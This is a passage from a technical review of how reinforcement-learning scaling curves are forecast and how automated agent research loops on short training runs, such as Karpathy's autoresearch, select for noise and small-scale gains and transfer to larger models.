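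The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, here A − D/C^B. When fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an implausible ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run leveled off. The fitting program considered only sigmoid ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. This restriction could hide how uncertain the ceiling is in a shorter run, but it does not explain the good result here, since 0.645 is well inside the range.

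The error margin of 0.02 comes from repeating the ScaleRL run three times and does not cover the extra uncertainty from fitting a shorter run. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 steps and usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the pass rate rises too irregularly during them. A run of 4,000 GPU-hours leaves only about 17 measurements to estimate three parameters. Noise in small pretraining runs makes extrapolated scaling laws unreliable for a similar reason.

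A forecast also fails if training becomes unstable. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours in these experiments. Training often became unstable after 10–15% of answers hit the length limit and were cut off, so the share of truncated answers is a useful warning sign that is missed by tracking only the pass rate.

### Other curves fit the early data equally well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the sigmoid against a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

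R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line equals R₀. This line has no ceiling. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on math problems in one run and on math and coding problems in another. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

The two curves were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the math-and-coding run leveled off along the sigmoid. The researchers showed mathematically that both curves can approximate the same simplified learning process over a limited range, so a good early fit is weak evidence for either.

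Their estimates of A show how hard it is to predict the ceiling from early data. For the math run, the fitted ceiling was 1.0 on both a math test and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem on both. For the math-and-coding run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted training steps. The model had already reached 0.367, so the first estimate left about 12 points of improvement and the second left about one.

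Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles. They fitted straight lines to most of their runs because they could not reliably estimate ceilings before the runs leveled off. Models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster, so the speed of a recipe also depends on the starting model. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta also reported a straight-line trend, in which the pass rate on training problems rose with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the middle of a sigmoid also looks like a straight line, so this does not show that Meta's recipe has no ceiling.

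Researchers can also predict loss instead of the pass rate. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted power laws to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, though the improvement began to shrink above 32 billion parameters. These power laws address how learning changes with model size, which the sigmoid leaves open because Khatri and colleagues fit each model separately.

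#### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on hundreds of real training runs. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. The skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than repeating the last value they saw and 1 for a perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Smooth loss curves | Reinforcement learning rewards |
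|---|---|---|
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The curve-fitting methods used only the numbers, while the language models also received the run's settings, description and code. The description and code accounted for about a third of the best language model's advantage on reward curves. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Very short runs may show no difference between recipes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several reinforcement learning methods on a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps, and the results differed no more than repeated runs of the same method did. By comparison, the longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted 7,400 steps.

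It is also unclear how widely their specific results apply. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) points out that most of the study used one set of about 53,000 math problems, which may be too easy for stronger models, and calls for researchers to repeat it on other data. *IsoCompute Playbook* found a similar reversal with other models and problems, but did not test whether CISPO, 32-bit arithmetic or longer answers raise the ceiling there too.

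## What automated search on five-minute runs selects for

An automated search chooses between small training runs hundreds of times, so even a slight bias in each choice can add up. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an AI agent run about 700 short experiments to improve the training code of a small language model. The agent kept about 20 changes, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11%. Gains from very short runs can therefore carry over to a larger model, though this one was still tiny by frontier standards. The same kind of search also picks changes that help only in short runs and changes that scored well by chance.

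### How the agent searches

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a simple version of the procedure. The agent edits one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It trains the new version for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures validation loss in bits per byte, which allows fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It completes about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight.

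The 700 experiments came from a private version, which worked on a 12-layer model from Karpathy's public project *nanochat*. In nanochat, the number of layers determines the model's width, learning rate and amount of training text. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the experiments took two days, or about four minutes each if the agent ran them one at a time.

Schmid (2026), in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, lists the main kinds of change the agent found:

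- The model normalized its attention queries and keys but did not multiply them by a scale factor afterward, so attention spread too evenly across tokens. The agent added the factor.
- It added regularization to the value embeddings, which are extra lookup tables that feed into attention.
- It adjusted the attention window, which limits how far back some layers can look.
- It improved AdamW's averaging constants, the schedule for weight decay and the initial values of the parameters.

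Most of these are better settings or corrections of oversights. Kahn notes that some critics saw little difference between this approach and AutoML, an older set of methods that search automatically for good settings and designs. Karpathy replied that the agent can write any code it likes and learn from its earlier experiments. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project, and it added some new architectural components that helped.

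### What a time limit rewards

A fixed time limit lets the agent compare any two changes, but Karpathy points out that the search then finds the best model for that machine in that time. A change can improve the result by helping the model learn more per token or by fitting more tokens or updates into the five minutes.

Several searches found gains of the latter kind. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, shows an earlier session of 83 runs in which one of the 15 accepted changes halved the batch size to give the model more updates. Larger models needed larger batches. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a batch of about 0.5 million tokens that Karpathy had tuned on 12 layers was too small for 26 layers, and doubling it helped cut training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

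*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes 1,197 agent experiments on three tasks. On the 12-layer nanochat model, part of the improvement came from fitting more training tokens into the fixed budget. The New Guard, a small website, ran Karpathy's public version 127 times on a laptop GPU and found that only changes that made the model faster helped. This is weak evidence from a single machine, but a slower GPU has the same effect as a shorter time limit.

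The time limit sometimes favors a larger model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on Karpathy's task first widened the model from 50 to 94 million parameters. Their last accepted change removed one of its eight layers, which cut the parameters by 8% and allowed 14.4% more updates. The search selected for the size that learns most in the time allowed, and a longer limit would favor a larger model.

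A short time limit also penalizes methods whose overhead shrinks as models grow. For example, constrained Hyper-Connections would reduce the number of tokens processed in five minutes by about 21% in a narrow model but by less than 7% in a wide one. Five-minute runs also can't reveal problems that take hundreds of billions of tokens to develop, such as the instability in 8-bit training.

Repeated selection strengthens these biases because each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next test. After the agent halves the batch size, for example, it will look for a learning rate that suits the smaller batch. Larger batches may then look worse than they would with a learning rate tuned for them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) compares the keep-or-discard rule to climbing a hill by taking only upward steps.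 Such a search can't reach an improvement that requires two changes if each does harm on its own.

### How noise creates false winners

Even identical training runs end with slightly different losses. If the agent tried 700 changes that had no effect, about 16 of the runs (2.3%) would beat the average by more than two standard deviations, and the best would beat it by about three.

The agent would keep fewer than 16 of these, because each run has to beat the lowest loss so far. If the runs differ only by chance, the expected number of new records after the first run is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6. The log would show about six improvements and a falling loss, although the model had not improved.

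Lucky results also make the agent reject good changes. Suppose the current version got a loss two standard deviations below its own average. A change that lowers the average loss by one standard deviation then has only a 16% chance of beating that result, because its run must land at least one standard deviation below its new average. The agent could avoid this by rerunning the current version, but that takes time away from new ideas.

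Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this kind of search overstates progress. The language models they studied rewrote their own instructions instead of running training experiments, but the acceptance rule was the same. At each step, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was higher than accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

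After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the ones they were meant to replace. Harmful changes need a lot of luck to be accepted, so their measured results are especially misleading when they win. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement noise. When it wins, it looks better than the current version by about half a standard deviation on average.

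How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the proposed changes truly differ. If their true effects have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average proposal is

s²/(s² + e²)

When s and e are equal, half of the lead is luck. This formula assumes that both vary along a bell curve.

The bias toward short runs adds to this. Suppose changes vary equally in their true effects at small and large scale, but the correlation between the two is 0.5. On average, half of the winner's real lead would carry over to the large model, which is a quarter of the lead the agent measured. Repeating the small runs would remove the luck but not improve the correlation.

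An example from *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents improve already trained models, shows how luck alone can inflate a score. One agent changed how it combined several models, and the score rose from 63.28 to 64.58. It then repeated the evaluation with three more random seeds, and the average of the four was 63.97, almost half of the apparent gain having disappeared.

### How far Karpathy's gains carried

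The 24-layer test is good evidence that Karpathy's agent found mostly real improvements. nanochat's leaderboard tracks how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches the average score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.6-billion-parameter model from 2019, on 22 tests. With the agent's changes, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The new version used about 8% less training text and processed each token slightly faster, yet its validation loss was marginally lower.

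Scores on the 22 tests are noisier than the loss. Karpathy trained the previous version seven times with identical settings, and three of the seven models fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. All seven averaged 0.2571, while five runs of the new version averaged 0.2690. If both versions vary equally between runs, this difference is almost four times its standard error. Karpathy averaged all five runs instead of reporting the best, so selection did not inflate the result.

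Changes that had won by luck alone would not have produced this speedup. But testing all the changes together does not show how much each one contributed, and some may have done nothing. Schmid reports that all of them carried over to 24 layers. The leaderboard gives the combined speedup only at that size, so it does not show whether the gain grew or shrank between 12 and 24 layers.

The gap between the two sizes was also small. *Scaling Ladder*, by jkminder, lists 286 million parameters for a 12-layer model, and *nanochat-d24* (2026) lists 1.38 billion for the 24-layer version. These counts include large lookup tables that need little compute. Doubling both depth and width multiplies the other parameters by about eight. With eight times as much text, the larger run takes up to 64 times as much compute.

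| Step in scale | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 12 to 24 layers | Up to 64x |
| 24 layers (about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) to a 10²⁶ FLOP run | About 2.5 million x |

Even the larger run was no bigger than a typical proxy run. On a logarithmic scale, the test covered less than a quarter of the distance from the 12-layer model to the frontier. Over a similar range of model sizes, poorly scaled settings removed most of Muon's speedup over AdamW. Many of the agent's changes were also to settings, which are the choices most likely to need readjusting in a larger model.

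Safdar and Saadeldin had less success when they moved to a larger problem. Over about ten weeks, their agent ran roughly 100 experiments on an image-recognition model, starting with small image datasets and ending with ImageNet, a much larger one. Some choices that had improved the small model made the larger one worse, so they recommend retesting earlier decisions whenever the scale changes. Their study covers only one agent and one unusual architecture, and the images changed along with the model, so model size may not explain all the reversals.

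### If compute stays fixed

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider what would happen if AI systems did research with a fixed amount of compute. Economists usually model an AI system's capability C as

C = A × T

where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. In this model, better algorithms help equally at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains at high compute, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale. They offer an extreme alternative:

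C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A equals T. If T is 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 then has no effect until compute grows, so research on fixed compute would eventually stall.

Researchers may have found methods that work better at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. They would instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that available resources influence which technologies people develop.

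Cunningham and colleagues present this as a reason rapid progress might be possible even without more compute. It also implies a risk for a developer who uses small runs to prepare for a large one, because years of successful research could produce methods that suit only the small runs. The argument is theoretical, and they do not test it. Many methods give a constant gain at every scale, and research on fixed compute could still find those.

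It is also unclear how far today's agents could push methods in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup. But people working on small runs can also favor ideas that fail at larger scales. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post about human improvements on a similar task, warns that not all of them will work at larger scales.

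### Training a model's judgment on small runs

Developers could also use the results of small experiments to train a language model to propose research ideas or predict which ones will work. Such a model would probably inherit the bias toward methods that suit small runs. This is an inference from how the training would work, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a language model is trained to predict how a proposed change will affect loss in a five-minute run, and is rewarded when its prediction matches the measured effect. A method that helps only large models would appear in this data as a failure, so the language model would reject it more reliably as its predictions improved. For example, a perfect predictor of small-run results would rank multi-token prediction below ordinary training, even though multi-token prediction helps large code models. More examples from small runs would not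 correct the mistake, because each would accurately record what happens at small scale.

A language model that has learned to expect a method to fail could do more damage than an ordinary search, because it may never propose the method. When an agent tests a method in a small run and rejects it, the test leaves a record, and a researcher may later notice that the method's disadvantage shrinks as models grow. The language model could also extend the lesson to new ideas, for instance by avoiding anything that gives a small model an extra task.

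The bias might be weaker in practice. Language models are trained on papers about large training runs, so their predictions may already reflect that some methods work only at scale. A developer could also include the size of each experiment in the training examples and have the model predict results at a larger size. But the model could learn how effects change with size only if the examples covered a wide enough range of sizes.

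### Testing the winners at larger sizes

Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", which is an effective way to remove false winners. With *nanochat*, a 12-layer test takes about five minutes on eight GPUs and a 24-layer run takes about two hours. Testing 20 accepted changes one at a time at 24 layers would therefore take about 40 hours, slightly less than the original search.

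Testing all 700 changes at that size would take about 58 days, so most rejected ideas would never be retested. Promoting a few of them at random would not help much. If seven of the 680 rejected changes would have worked at scale, a random sample of 20 would have a 19% chance of including at least one. A developer would do better to promote ideas whose disadvantage shrinks between two small sizes, or ideas with a theoretical reason to need a larger model.

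Another option is to reward agents for the gain that the trend across model sizes predicts at frontier scale, instead of the result at one size. This would be better than rewarding the slope alone, because a change could have a steep upward slope just by doing very badly in the smallest model. But extrapolating so far greatly magnifies noise. Suppose an agent measures a change's gain at 12 and 24 layers and extends a straight line, on a logarithmic scale of compute, to 10²⁶ FLOP. The random error in the prediction would be almost six times the error in either measurement. Choosing the best of hundreds of these predictions would mostly reward luck, so this method needs repeated runs at several sizes.

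Repeated seeds are already common in some contests. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model in as few steps as possible. A record counts only if the average of eight runs with different seeds confirms it. If each run has the same amount of noise, averaging eight runs reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.8. An agent could save compute by running each idea once and repeating only the apparent winners, as long as it ignored each winner's first result when estimating the gain.

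Stricter acceptance rules may help less than expected. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None of the stricter rules in their main study beat simply keeping any version that scored better, when compared over a whole search. Testing the starting version and the current one on 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but didn't necessarily improve the search. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 percentage points.

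In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that researchers at frontier laboratories also try each idea at several scales and look at the trend, but never know for certain that it will continue. He therefore argued that laboratories have to keep devoting compute to very large runs, because a team that works only on making small runs more efficient may end up with methods that no longer scale.
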